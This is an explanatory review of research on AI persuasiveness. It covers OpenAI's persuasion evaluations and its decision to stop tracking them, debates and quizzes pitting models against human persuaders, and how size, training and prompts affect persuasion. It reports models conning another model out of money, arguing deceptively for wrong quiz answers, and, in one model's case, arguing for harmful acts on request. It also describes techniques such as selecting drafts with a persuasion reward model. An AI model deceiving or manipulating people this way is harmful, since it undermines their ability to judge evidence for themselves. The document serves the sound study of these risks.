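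Those three wins are hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't specify whether it counted any lead as a win or only statistically significant leads. If any lead counted, an equally persuasive model should have won about six of the twelve, and three wins would suggest that GPT-4o was somewhat behind. If only significant leads counted, chance alone would produce fewer than one win, and three would suggest that GPT-4o was ahead on some topics or with some readers.

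For the voice version, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people about hypothetical party preferences. Some listened to an audio clip by GPT-4o or a person, and others spoke with one or the other. All lived in US states where three forecasters considered the Senate race safe, so the experiment was unlikely to affect a real election. OpenAI measured the effects immediately and again after a week.

| Persuader | Immediate effect | One week later |
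|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conversation | 5.74% | 0.82% |
| Person, conversation | 8.85% | 1.78% |
| GPT-4o, audio clip | 6.08% | −0.72% |
| Person, audio clip | 7.82% | 1.19% |

Conversations with GPT-4o had 65% of the human effect, and its audio clips had 78%. OpenAI graded the voice version Low. Talking with GPT-4o moved people no more than listening to its clip did. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by contrast, written conversation with the same model was clearly more persuasive than a static message. The early voice version may have used conversation less well, or party preference may be harder to argue about than a single policy.

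After a week, the effects had almost disappeared, as had those of the human persuaders. GPT-4o's conversations kept 14% of their initial effect, while human persuaders kept 20% in conversation and 15% with clips. The fading therefore seems to have more to do with party preferences, or with single short exposures, than with AI. OpenAI also played participants clips for the opposing side to undo any influence, but this cannot have caused the fading because it happened after the second survey.

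If OpenAI split the 3,800 people evenly between the four treatments and a control group, and recorded a simple choice between two parties, each effect would have a 95% confidence interval of about 5 percentage points either way. The gap between GPT-4o and the human conversations could then be due to chance. A finer scale or a rating before the conversation would narrow the intervals, but probably not enough to distinguish GPT-4o's one-week effects from zero.

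### Ranking replies against Reddit posts

In its later system cards, OpenAI relies on a test that ranks a model's writing against human writing from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with 4 million members. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. OpenAI gives the example of a post arguing that visitors should take off their shoes by default. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their minds.

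OpenAI collected old posts from the forum and persuasive human replies to them, then had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators read a post with either a human or an AI reply and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. From 3,000 of these grades, OpenAI calculated what it calls the model's percentile, the probability that a randomly chosen AI reply would receive a higher grade than a randomly chosen human one.

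A model as persuasive as the human repliers would be at about the 50th percentile. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, was at the 38th percentile, o1-mini at the 77th and o1 in the high 80s, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users*. In January 2025, OpenAI placed GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all between the 80th and 90th percentiles. It saw no clear superhuman performance, for which it would have expected a score well above the 95th percentile.

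The percentile measures how often AI replies beat human replies, but not by how much. If the human replies to a post have average grades between 2 and 3, a model whose replies all average 3.1 and a model whose replies all average 5 are both at the 100th percentile. A score near the top of the scale is so weak evidence of superhuman persuasion, and a good speechwriter might well score above the 95th percentile too. To distinguish superhuman persuasion from skilled human persuasion, OpenAI would have needed replies from skilled persuaders as a second baseline.

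A more serious weakness is that the evaluators were not the people the replies were meant to persuade. An evaluator who has always kept her shoes on indoors may give a reply in favour of shoes the full 5 points without changing her own opinion, and the person who wrote the post might have found the same reply irritating. The forum has its own measure of changed minds, the delta, but OpenAI could not use it for replies it never posted. University of Zurich researchers covertly posted AI replies there. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, puts GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's ratings and at the 98th in that live experiment.

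OpenAI also had people read two short political messages from different models, as if on social media, and pick the more persuasive one. Both messages supported the same side and came from the same prompt, which might call for logic, sarcasm or disparagement. o1 beat GPT-4o 53.3% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, and an updated GPT-4o beat o3-mini. This design works well for detecting small differences between models. It has no human baseline, though, and a reader can prefer one message even if neither would change her vote.

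### Games in which one model persuades another

Two further tests in the system cards involve no human participants. In MakeMePay, a model plays a con artist and tries to get money from GPT-4o, which has been told that it just received $100 and should be rational about using it. OpenAI runs 1,000 conversations and records how often GPT-4o pays and what share of the total money it hands over.

Ranking models by how often they are paid can give the opposite order from ranking them by how much money they take. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* reports that GPT-4.5 received a payment in 57% of conversations, the most of any model in that comparison, mainly by asking for a few dollars at a time. Deep research took the largest share of the money, 21%, but OpenAI's *Deep research system card* reports that it was paid in only 36% of its conversations. That works out to about $58 per successful attempt.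 The version of o3-mini without safety training was paid in 79% of conversations but took only 9% of the money, or about $11 each time. Which model is the best manipulator depends on whether many small frauds or a few large ones are the greater concern.

In MakeMeSay, a model has to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword, such as "crate", without GPT-4o guessing the word afterwards. GPT-4.5 succeeded 72% of the time and deep research 24%, less than GPT-4o itself. But raters had put deep research's arguments between the 80th and 90th percentiles on ChangeMyView. A single grade for persuasion covers both writing a convincing argument and steering a conversation towards a word, although these are evidently different abilities.

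These games are cheap, quick to repeat and free of ethical problems, since nobody loses money or comes away with a false belief. FAR.AI's *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* notes that human experiments are costly and hard to justify on harmful topics, but also warns that simulated persuadees are unrealistic and do not reliably model human belief. Anthropic's unsuccessful attempt to replace human raters with models supports this warning. A high score may also reflect a weakness peculiar to GPT-4o, the target in all these games. Researchers still commonly use models in place of human participants. For example, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also measured persuasion between models in Shanghai AI Laboratory's February 2026 risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*.

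### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Over six months, OpenAI's published tests moved away from measuring human opinions. The company measured them directly for GPT-4o in August 2024, had people grade arguments for o3-mini and deep research, and listed only the two games between models for GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In the cards for deep research and GPT-4.5, it wrote that it was reconsidering its approach. Real influence operations on its platform often involved repeated exposure or emotional reliance, and their success depended on how the operators personalised and distributed the content. A test of a single argument would not measure these factors.

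Two months later OpenAI dropped the persuasion category. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, tests can measure it, the harm would be new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of its risks needed solutions at the level of society. It also left persuasion off its list of research categories, which covers risks it considers worth studying but not yet ready to track.

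OpenAI didn't specify which criterion persuasion failed. Severity alone probably doesn't explain the decision, because the 2023 framework included persuasion and defined catastrophic risk in nearly the same terms, as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to many people. The requirements that the harm be new, and immediate or irreversible, are harder to meet, because propaganda is old and a misled public can sometimes change its mind again. The revision also put more weight on automated tests that could keep up with frequent releases, and an experiment with 3,800 people and a follow-up survey a week later is hard to fit into that schedule. OpenAI did not give this as a reason for dropping persuasion, but it would have made the category awkward to keep.

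OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that instead of the tests, the company relies on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These rules may well prevent harm, but they don't measure how persuasive a new model is, and investigators can only find misuse that has already begun. Some related risks stayed in the framework. One research category, on models that act independently for long periods, includes successful social engineering, and another includes deceiving the people who oversee a model.

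Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected reactions for Fortune to OpenAI's decision to handle malicious persuasion through its terms of service. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings and two other research organisations, objected that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion could be far more dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people living under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation against AI-manipulated media, thought the decision was a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies downgrading a risk just as their systems approached it. But an AI safety researcher who asked to remain anonymous found the decision reasonable, arguing that the risk is difficult to test before release and much less clear-cut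 than help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

Bogen's worry is hard to check against OpenAI's results, which show repeated Medium grades and no model close to High, because OpenAI had never published a test that could show a model reaching High. The anonymous researcher is right that the tests were poor, but that could be a reason to improve them, and OpenAI had said only two months earlier that it was working on this.

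In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the company's case unconvincing. He read OpenAI as having ordinary, reversible harms in mind, and doubted that the harms would stay that way as models improved. The voice experiment gives OpenAI some support, since the measured effects mostly vanished within a week, but it tested a single exposure to a 2024 model. OpenAI itself describes influence operations as involving repeated contact and emotional reliance, which is a reason not to expect their effects to fade the same way.

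OpenAI commits to publishing test results for every tracked category with each major release, but since April 2025 that commitment has not covered persuasion. Google DeepMind (2026), by contrast, added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. Outside researchers at FAR.AI tested newer models from both companies for willingness to persuade in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. They found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to argue for clearly harmful acts, whereas Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. The test counts attempts, so it doesn't measure whether the arguments would have persuaded anyone.

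### From a score to a change of mind

OpenAI tested GPT-4o both by ranking and by attitude shift, and it did better against humans in the ranking. Evaluators graded its replies above 80 to 90% of human replies from ChangeMyView. In spoken conversation, it moved people's party preferences only 65% as far as human persuaders did. These results can both be correct because the tests used different formats, model versions and human baselines. But anyone who had seen only the ranking would probably have expected GPT-4o to shift attitudes more than humans did.

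Even with the same format and baseline, a rank does not measure how much a model changes people's beliefs. If a typical forum reply changed the poster's mind 2% of the time and a model's replies did so 4% of the time, the model would be twice as persuasive and might rank very high, but 96% of its readers would keep their opinion. If the figures were 20% and 40%, the rank could be the same, but the model would be far more dangerous. To convert a percentile into an attitude shift, researchers would have to know how much the human replies changed people's views, which the ChangeMyView test does not measure.

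The scores from the games have no baseline. In MakeMePay, GPT-4o gave o3-mini 9% of the money available. In Google DeepMind's donation test, people who had not spoken to a chatbot still donated about £2.50 of their £20, or 12.5%. The comparison is limited, because giving to charity is very different from paying a con artist and GPT-4o is not a person. Still, a control condition in which GPT-4o was simply asked for money would have shown how much of the 9% was due to persuasion.

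## Live conversations: models against paid and expert human persuaders

In OpenAI's voice experiment, GPT-4o changed people's party preferences less than human speakers did. University and government researchers have since run similar contests in writing, with stronger human opponents over time. The first were crowd workers who had a few minutes to defend an assigned side. The most recent included world champion debaters who chose their own topics, had weeks to prepare and competed for a £1,000 prize.

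### Ten-minute debates with GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans from Prolific debate either GPT-4 or one another in writing. A computer randomly chose each participant's opponent, side and topic, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before learning which side they would defend. They then had four minutes for an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion, and rated their agreement again. In half of the conditions, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

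In the human baseline, two people debated without this information. The table shows how much each other condition raised or lowered the odds that a participant agreed more with their opponent after the debate.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81% | +26% to +161% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| Person with personal data | −16% | −42% to +23% |

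Only GPT-4 with personal data was significantly more persuasive than the human baseline. Excluding ties, it was more persuasive than a person 64% of the time, which is the paper's best-known figure. That figure follows from an 81% increase in odds, to 1.81 to 1: 1.81 / (1 + 1.81) is 64%. With personal data, GPT-4's advantage averaged 0.36 points on the five-point scale.

The paper originally concluded that personal data had made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive. But one condition can be significantly above a baseline, and another not, even when the two don't differ significantly from each other. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported a calculation error in *Author Correction*. The p-value for the direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal data was 0.07, not 0.04, and the interval ran from −3% to +128%. Personal data may well help a model persuade,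 but this experiment was too small to show it.

The human baseline was also low. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, participants tended to move towards the side they had been defending, perhaps because expressing a view hardens it. GPT-4 therefore beat human opponents who, on average, failed to move participants towards their own side. Those opponents had little time to think and often didn't believe what they were arguing. When Salvi and colleagues looked only at opponents who agreed with their assigned side, GPT-4 with personal data was still ahead, though the interval ran from 6% to 367%.

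GPT-4 was also handicapped by instructions that limited it to one or two sentences at each stage, so it wrote less than the people did. Participants recognised it as an AI about three-quarters of the time, and those who thought they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's position. They may have found it easier to concede to an AI, or they may have assumed that good arguments came from one. Salvi and colleagues suggested that later experiments include experts, such as competitive debaters and political campaign workers.

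### Quiz takers and right or wrong answers

Another experiment measured both persuasion and accuracy, using an online quiz that rewarded correct answers and included trivia and forecasting questions. Some people took the quiz alone, while others exchanged messages with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person who had a financial incentive to persuade them. Both the model and the human persuaders argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others.

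The researchers measured compliance, the share of questions on which the quiz taker chose the persuader's answer. Compliance was about 8 percentage points higher with Claude than with the human persuaders. People who took the quiz alone answered 70.2% of the questions correctly, and the table shows how the persuaders changed this accuracy.

| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
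|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% (+12.2) | 55.1% (−15.1) |
| Paid person | 78.0% (+7.8) | 62.4% (−7.8) |

In the notation used earlier for judge accuracy, a is 12.2 and b is 15.1 for Claude, and both are 7.8 for the human persuaders. The average persuasive effect, (a + b)/2, was therefore 13.7 points for Claude and 7.8 for the humans. If half the advice were honest and half deceptive, quiz takers' average accuracy would fall by 1.5 points with Claude and stay the same with a human persuader.

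Deceptive arguments had more room to change accuracy than honest ones because about 70% of answers were already correct. Claude's honest arguments reduced errors by about 41% (12.2 out of 29.8 percentage points), while its deceptive ones reduced correct answers by about 22% (15.1 out of 70.2). The larger drop in accuracy therefore doesn't mean that participants found lies more convincing than the truth.

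In a follow-up, the researchers tested DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, which showed only part of Claude's advantage over human persuaders. On the types of question the two experiments shared, quiz takers followed DeepSeek's advice 91.9% of the time when it was right and human advice 89.8% of the time, a gap that could be due to chance. When the advice was wrong, they followed DeepSeek 34.7% of the time and people 28.2%, a statistically significant difference. The follow-up reused the human results from the first experiment, so quiz takers were not randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a human persuader.

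Both models became less persuasive as the quiz went on. Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about a point with each question, so its lead had fallen to about 4 by the tenth. The human persuaders' persuasiveness didn't decline. Most of Claude's loss came on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. After a quiz taker had stayed confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. People may have concluded that Claude was unreliable, but the quiz gave them far more reason for suspicion than most chatbot conversations do, because the adviser was often wrong.

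### Tournament winners, debaters and canvassers

These human persuaders had a financial incentive to try hard, but nobody had selected or trained them. Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute (a government research body) and three universities, set out to find the best human persuaders they could. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 persuadees and 18,978 conversations.

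Three of the experiments concerned ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy, raise the state pension age or let more immigrants in. Persuadees rated their views on a 0 to 100 scale, had a written conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and then rated them again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic. The persuading models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their instructions were to rely on facts and evidence, which had worked best in earlier research.

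The researchers began with 132 ordinary crowd workers. To find better ones, they held a three-week, four-round tournament with 1,154 people and invited roughly the top tenth. The idea came from research on forecasting tournaments, which had also inspired Irving and Askell's hope of finding "superjudges".

The next group was 56 elite debaters, all at least semi-finalists in a major international competition and four of them world champions. They voted on which positions to argue, and the other human groups and the models then argued the same ones. Forty-three of them later returned for about eight hours of coaching. A coaching tool let them chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the persuadee. They could also pick any point in an old transcript and see what the AI would have written instead.

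The last group consisted of 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Shift relative to control (pp) | Model's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | £24 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, about 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
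| Elite debaters | £30 an hour, same prizes, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | As above, plus about 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 an hour, same prizes, a week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The leads have 95% intervals of about ±1.5 points, so all of them are statistically significant. The tournament winners and the debaters also earned a bonus averaging £8 to £10 per conversation, and it was larger the more persuasive they were relative to the AI.

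The models' lead over the coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone, while the other figures are averages over three experiments. Compared like for like, the lead fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it. The debaters improved by only about 1 point, which could be due to chance.

Selection and training did matter, since the coached debaters shifted opinions about twice as far as the random laypeople. The canvassers did no better than the tournament winners, despite their professional experience and much higher pay. That experience was in fundraising, which is quite different from debating a topic like the Parthenon Marbles with a stranger by text.

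An average can hide a few very persuasive people, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, below the models' average of 13.9. They pulled extreme scores towards the group average because a high score from about twenty conversations is partly luck. Without that adjustment, three people scored significantly higher than the models by the usual test, but about 16 would be expected to do so by chance if everyone were exactly as persuasive as the models.

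The models also led on each of the ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Their lead was larger among people who had initially disagreed with the position. In the first two experiments, persuadees with human partners were somewhat more likely to drop out before the final rating, which could have distorted the comparison, but the models stayed ahead even under the worst assumptions about the missing ratings.

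### Models at human speed

Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply and averaged 54 words. The models replied almost instantly and averaged 294 words. To find out how much these differences in speed and length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a condition in which the models had to wait about 92 seconds before replying and keep their messages to about 51 words on average.

The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore reset the requested length each day. If E is the debaters' average, M the model's average so far and p the share of the planned sample already collected, the new target was

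(E − pM) / (1 − p)

If E is 51 and a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of the sample, the target for the rest is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, which brings the final average to 51.

Under these limits, the models tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). Without the limits, the same models were 4.2 points more persuasive, so speed and length were enough to account for their entire lead over the best human group.

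Hackenburg and colleagues think that speed and length matter because they let a model present more information. An automated system counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation and found about 37 from unrestricted models and 12 from restricted ones. Persuadees also rated the restricted models lower, especially on the strength of their arguments and on how much the persuadees had learned. Those two ratings fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood. The average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the groups of humans and models.

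The restriction was randomly assigned, so it shows that slower, shorter messages persuade less. The evidence linking the number of claims to persuasion is weaker, because it comes from comparing groups that differed in many other ways. The number of claims also doesn't fully explain the results. After coaching, the debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a total of four to five. The restricted models made more than twice as many but only tied with them. Either the debaters chose better facts, or they were persuasive in ways that a count of facts doesn't measure.

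In the quiz experiment, Claude also wrote far more than the human persuaders, about 70 words per question against 14. But its advantage had a clearer statistical link to its use of words such as "absolutely" and "completely" than to the length of its messages. Confident wording may matter more in a short quiz, where there's little time to weigh evidence.

Knowing the persuadee's mind seems to matter less than one might expect. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) designed a game in which a persuader had to win someone over to one of three policy proposals by choosing which facts to reveal. Learning two particular facts she was missing would lead the persuadee to prefer the persuader's proposal, but learning all the missing facts would lead her to prefer another. In the hardest version, the persuader had to ask questions to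 find out what she knew and valued.

In that version, OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance at persuading a strictly rational computer program, while human persuaders did moderately well. o3 did better than the human persuaders when the persuadees were people, though the difference was statistically significant only when the game showed the persuader what the other player knew and valued. So o3 could persuade people without being able to work out their beliefs and plan around them. This fits the speed test results, since a model that supplies plenty of material doesn't need to know in advance which part will work.

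### Money, and the following months

Moving a slider on a survey costs participants no money, so in their fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues gave persuadees a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to explain concretely what donations achieve.

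In the first version of the paper, released in June 2026, people who had talked with Claude gave 17.2 percentage points more of their bonus than the control group, and people who had talked with a canvasser gave 6.4 points more. The revised version reports a 14.7-point difference in the model's favour, or about 15p per person.

Persuadees rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging donations that the researchers asked about, including six that its instructions hadn't mentioned. Claude may have used all seven well, but people who enjoy a conversation tend to rate everything about it more highly, so the ratings are weak evidence of why persuadees donated.

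In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back. For most people who had discussed a policy, the conversation had been five to ten months earlier. The models' persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had also faded substantially. If both effects shrank in the same proportion, the models' 4.6-point lead over elite debaters would have fallen to about 0.7 points. The effect on donations was no longer detectable when people received a new £1 to share. Hackenburg and colleagues hadn't preregistered this follow-up, and the people who returned may differ from those who didn't.

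GPT-4o's spoken conversations kept a similar share of their effect after only a week. The effects of written arguments about specific policies may last longer than those of a spoken appeal about party preference, but in both cases most of the effect of a single conversation was temporary. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may talk with an AI many times, and it is unknown whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. The quiz results suggest that repetition could also weaken it, at least when the model is often wrong.

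### Conversation outside the experiment

All these conversations took place in writing, where canvassers can't use their voices or facial expressions. Hackenburg and colleagues agree that people might do better in person, but cite two large studies that give some reason to doubt it. In one, political messages in video were only slightly more persuasive than the same messages in text. In the other, sympathetic listening in video conversations didn't make people more persuasive. Neither study tested a courtroom or a negotiation, where a speaker's reputation and presence may matter more.

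The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked with. Much persuasion by text takes place between friends, or between doctors and patients, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that a model's lead over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom people already trust. Experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might also do better than the groups in the study. Hackenburg and colleagues also acknowledge that although giving away part of a £1 bonus is a real decision, a vote or a monthly donation may be much harder to influence.

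Payment is probably the most important difference from everyday life. The people being persuaded earned about £12 an hour and knew a conversation was coming, and people who would never have volunteered might react differently. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes the psychologist Tom Stafford, who doubts that most of us give opposing views 14 minutes of sincere attention in daily life. Hackenburg and colleagues make much the same point and add that the number of people a message reaches often matters more than how persuasive it is.

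These objections don't undermine the comparison inside the experiment, because the human persuaders worked under the same conditions as the models. Two rules of the chat platform are relevant to it, though. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out text written by AI, and human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaigner working outside the experiment could paste in prepared answers within seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may have slowed people down. Since speed and length could explain the models' whole lead over the debaters, the rules may have put the humans at a considerable disadvantage. Nobody has yet tested debaters who can use their own prepared answers.

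### Whether a lead in volume is a lead in skill

One could say that a model that wins only because it types faster isn't really better at persuading. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, instead regards the limits on speed and length as artificial constraints on the AI. Clark is right about predicting what a chatbot will do in practice, because no operator would make it wait 92 seconds. But the tie still suggests that, word for word, these models were no better than a well-prepared debater, and that their advantage would shrink wherever space is short, as in a text message or a brief post.

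In *Language models are persuasive* (2025), which discusses earlier experiments, the psychologist Stafford draws a more optimistic conclusion from the importance of facts. Stafford argues that if models persuade by giving evidence, they persuade in the way we would want anyone to, and what they can make people believe depends on what someone can reasonably claim about the world. Models that spread falsehoods would lose people's trust, and with it their influence.

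This argument works only if people can tell good evidence from bad, and in the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, they mostly couldn't. An automated system checked the persuaders' claims against the web. On average, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. The correlation between actual accuracy and the accuracy persuadees perceived was 0.05, which means actual accuracy accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in perceived accuracy.

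Psychologists have long distinguished between weighing an argument and relying on a cue, such as the speaker's apparent expertise. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* describes this theory and suggests that models may be strongest when people are weighing arguments. But a long list of facts can also work as a cue. Someone who receives 37 claims in 14 minutes can't check many of them, and may reasonably suppose that a speaker who knows so much is probably right.

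In the quiz, people did lose trust in Claude, as Stafford predicts, after holding on to the right answer against its arguments. But many participants already knew the answer. On a policy such as the two-child benefit cap, few would know the relevant figures, so a false one could go unnoticed and leave their trust in the model intact. Supplying true facts is fair persuasion, but a model that invents facts manipulates people through the same habit of responding to evidence that Stafford finds reassuring.

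### Why pooled results showed parity

In December 2025, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* reported almost no difference between models and people. It combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. To compare results from different scales, it used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two groups by the standard deviation of individual scores. The pooled value was 0.02 in the models' favour, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

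Hackenburg and colleagues measured clearly larger leads. If individual attitudes had a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points, which is typical of a 0 to 100 scale, a lead of 4.6 points would be a g of about 0.15 to 0.18, and a lead of 8.2 points would be about 0.27 to 0.33. The human opponents in their study were also stronger, so weaker opposition can't explain the larger leads.

Older models are part of the explanation. The search for studies ended in May 2025, five months before Hackenburg and colleagues began. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, four used GPT-4, and the other three used Claude models older than Claude 4.

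The format probably mattered as well. Seven comparisons used a single static message, and five of those messages were under 200 words. A limit like that removes most of the advantage a model gets from writing quickly and at length. The meta-analysis also includes two comparisons from the debates in which GPT-4 could write only a sentence or two at a time. Parity under these conditions is roughly what one would expect from the speed test.

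The pooled data can't confirm this explanation. When the conversational format was analysed on its own, it gave models an extra advantage of only about 0.05, which was not statistically significant. A combined analysis that also accounted for the model and the subject area raised the figure to 0.49, but it estimated six quantities from 12 data points and, according to the meta-analysis, may have fitted noise. About three quarters of the variation in the studies' results also reflected real differences between them rather than chance, so the average of 0.02 is a poor guide to how a current model would do in any one contest.

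## Which properties of a model make it more persuasive

In Anthropic's 2024 study, each new generation of Claude scored higher on persuasiveness than the one before. If general capability explains that trend, persuasiveness should keep rising as models improve. But if the trend comes from training and prompting, a small model with the right training might persuade people as well as a large one. Researchers separate these explanations by varying the model or its instructions while keeping the persuasion task the same.

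### Size

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that developers adjust during training. For *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 models write 720 messages on ten US policy issues. They recruited 25,982 American adults, who each read one of these messages, a message by a human writer, or nothing. The team gave every open model the same additional training in following instructions, so that differences in this training wouldn't be mistaken for effects of size.

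A message from a model of average size moved opinions 5.8 percentage points. The effect rose by 1.26 points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the parameter count, so a tenfold larger model gains

1.26 × ln 10 ≈ 2.9 points

Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters raises persuasiveness by 2.9 points, and so does going from 70 billion to 700 billion. The second step takes ten times as many extra parameters for the same gain, which is why Hackenburg and Tappin's team wrote of sharply diminishing returns. But a logarithmic curve has no upper limit, so if developers made models ten times larger every few years, persuasiveness would go up by the same amount each time.

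The team bases its argument for a ceiling mainly on a second finding. They scored each model from 0 to 3 on whether its messages were readable, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Models scoring 2 or less persuaded essentially nobody, and once the team adjusted for this score, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. Message length, reading level and emotional or moral language didn't predict it either. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo already had perfect scores, so larger models could not score higher.

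Comparisons between individual models fit this explanation. The team assumed that the two proprietary models had 300 billion parameters each. By the formula, they should have been about 4.7 points more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion, but neither was significantly more persuasive. The incoherent small models probably make the average slope steeper than it is among competent ones. However, the team had not preregistered this analysis, and the experiment covered only single short messages. Extra ability might help a model more in a conversation.

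### Training, prompts and personal data

Hackenburg and Tappin's later paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested persuasion through conversation. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, British adults discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models, for about nine minutes on average. The experiments involved 42,357 people, some of whom are counted more than once in the published total of 76,977 participants.

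The experiments compared four ways of making a model more persuasive: using more computing power in its initial training, changing the training that follows (post-training), changing its instructions, and giving it information about the participant. The table shows how much each added to the attitude shift.

| Change | Effect before the change (pp) | Added effect (pp) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
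| Ten times the computing power | 10.6 | 1.6 | 15% |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 8.6 | 3.5 | 41% |
| Choosing the most persuasive draft, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 | 32% |
| Choosing the most persuasive draft, proprietary models | 9.8 | 0.6 | 6% |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 | 27% |
| Personal data | 8.5 | 0.4 | 5% |

The estimated effect of computing power is most reliable for the open models, which the team had trained for conversation in the same way. Among these models, each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.8 points. Among models that companies had trained by their own undisclosed methods, the estimate was 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9.

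Size is a poor guide to how persuasive these company-trained models are, as OpenAI's two versions of GPT-4o show. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers treat the two as equal in scale. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.6 points, the same gain would take about 160 times the computing power. The March version also beat GPT-4.5, which outside estimates put at over five times its scale. OpenAI hasn't disclosed exactly how the two versions differ, so the comparison can't show which part of the training mattered.

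The researchers also trained models to persuade, in two ways. In the first, they continued a model's training on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their earlier experiment, so that it would imitate them. In the second, they used 56,283 conversations to train a separate "reward model" to predict how much a reply would change the participant's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the largest predicted effect.

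Imitation added a statistically insignificant 0.3 points to the open models' effect, while choosing among drafts added 2.3. Copying conversations with large shifts may have helped little partly because many of them were with people who were easy to persuade. In the preprint of the *Levers* paper, choosing among drafts raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The paper's headline figure of a 51% gain from post-training probably comes from this result. The method helped proprietary models much less, perhaps because their drafts were more alike.

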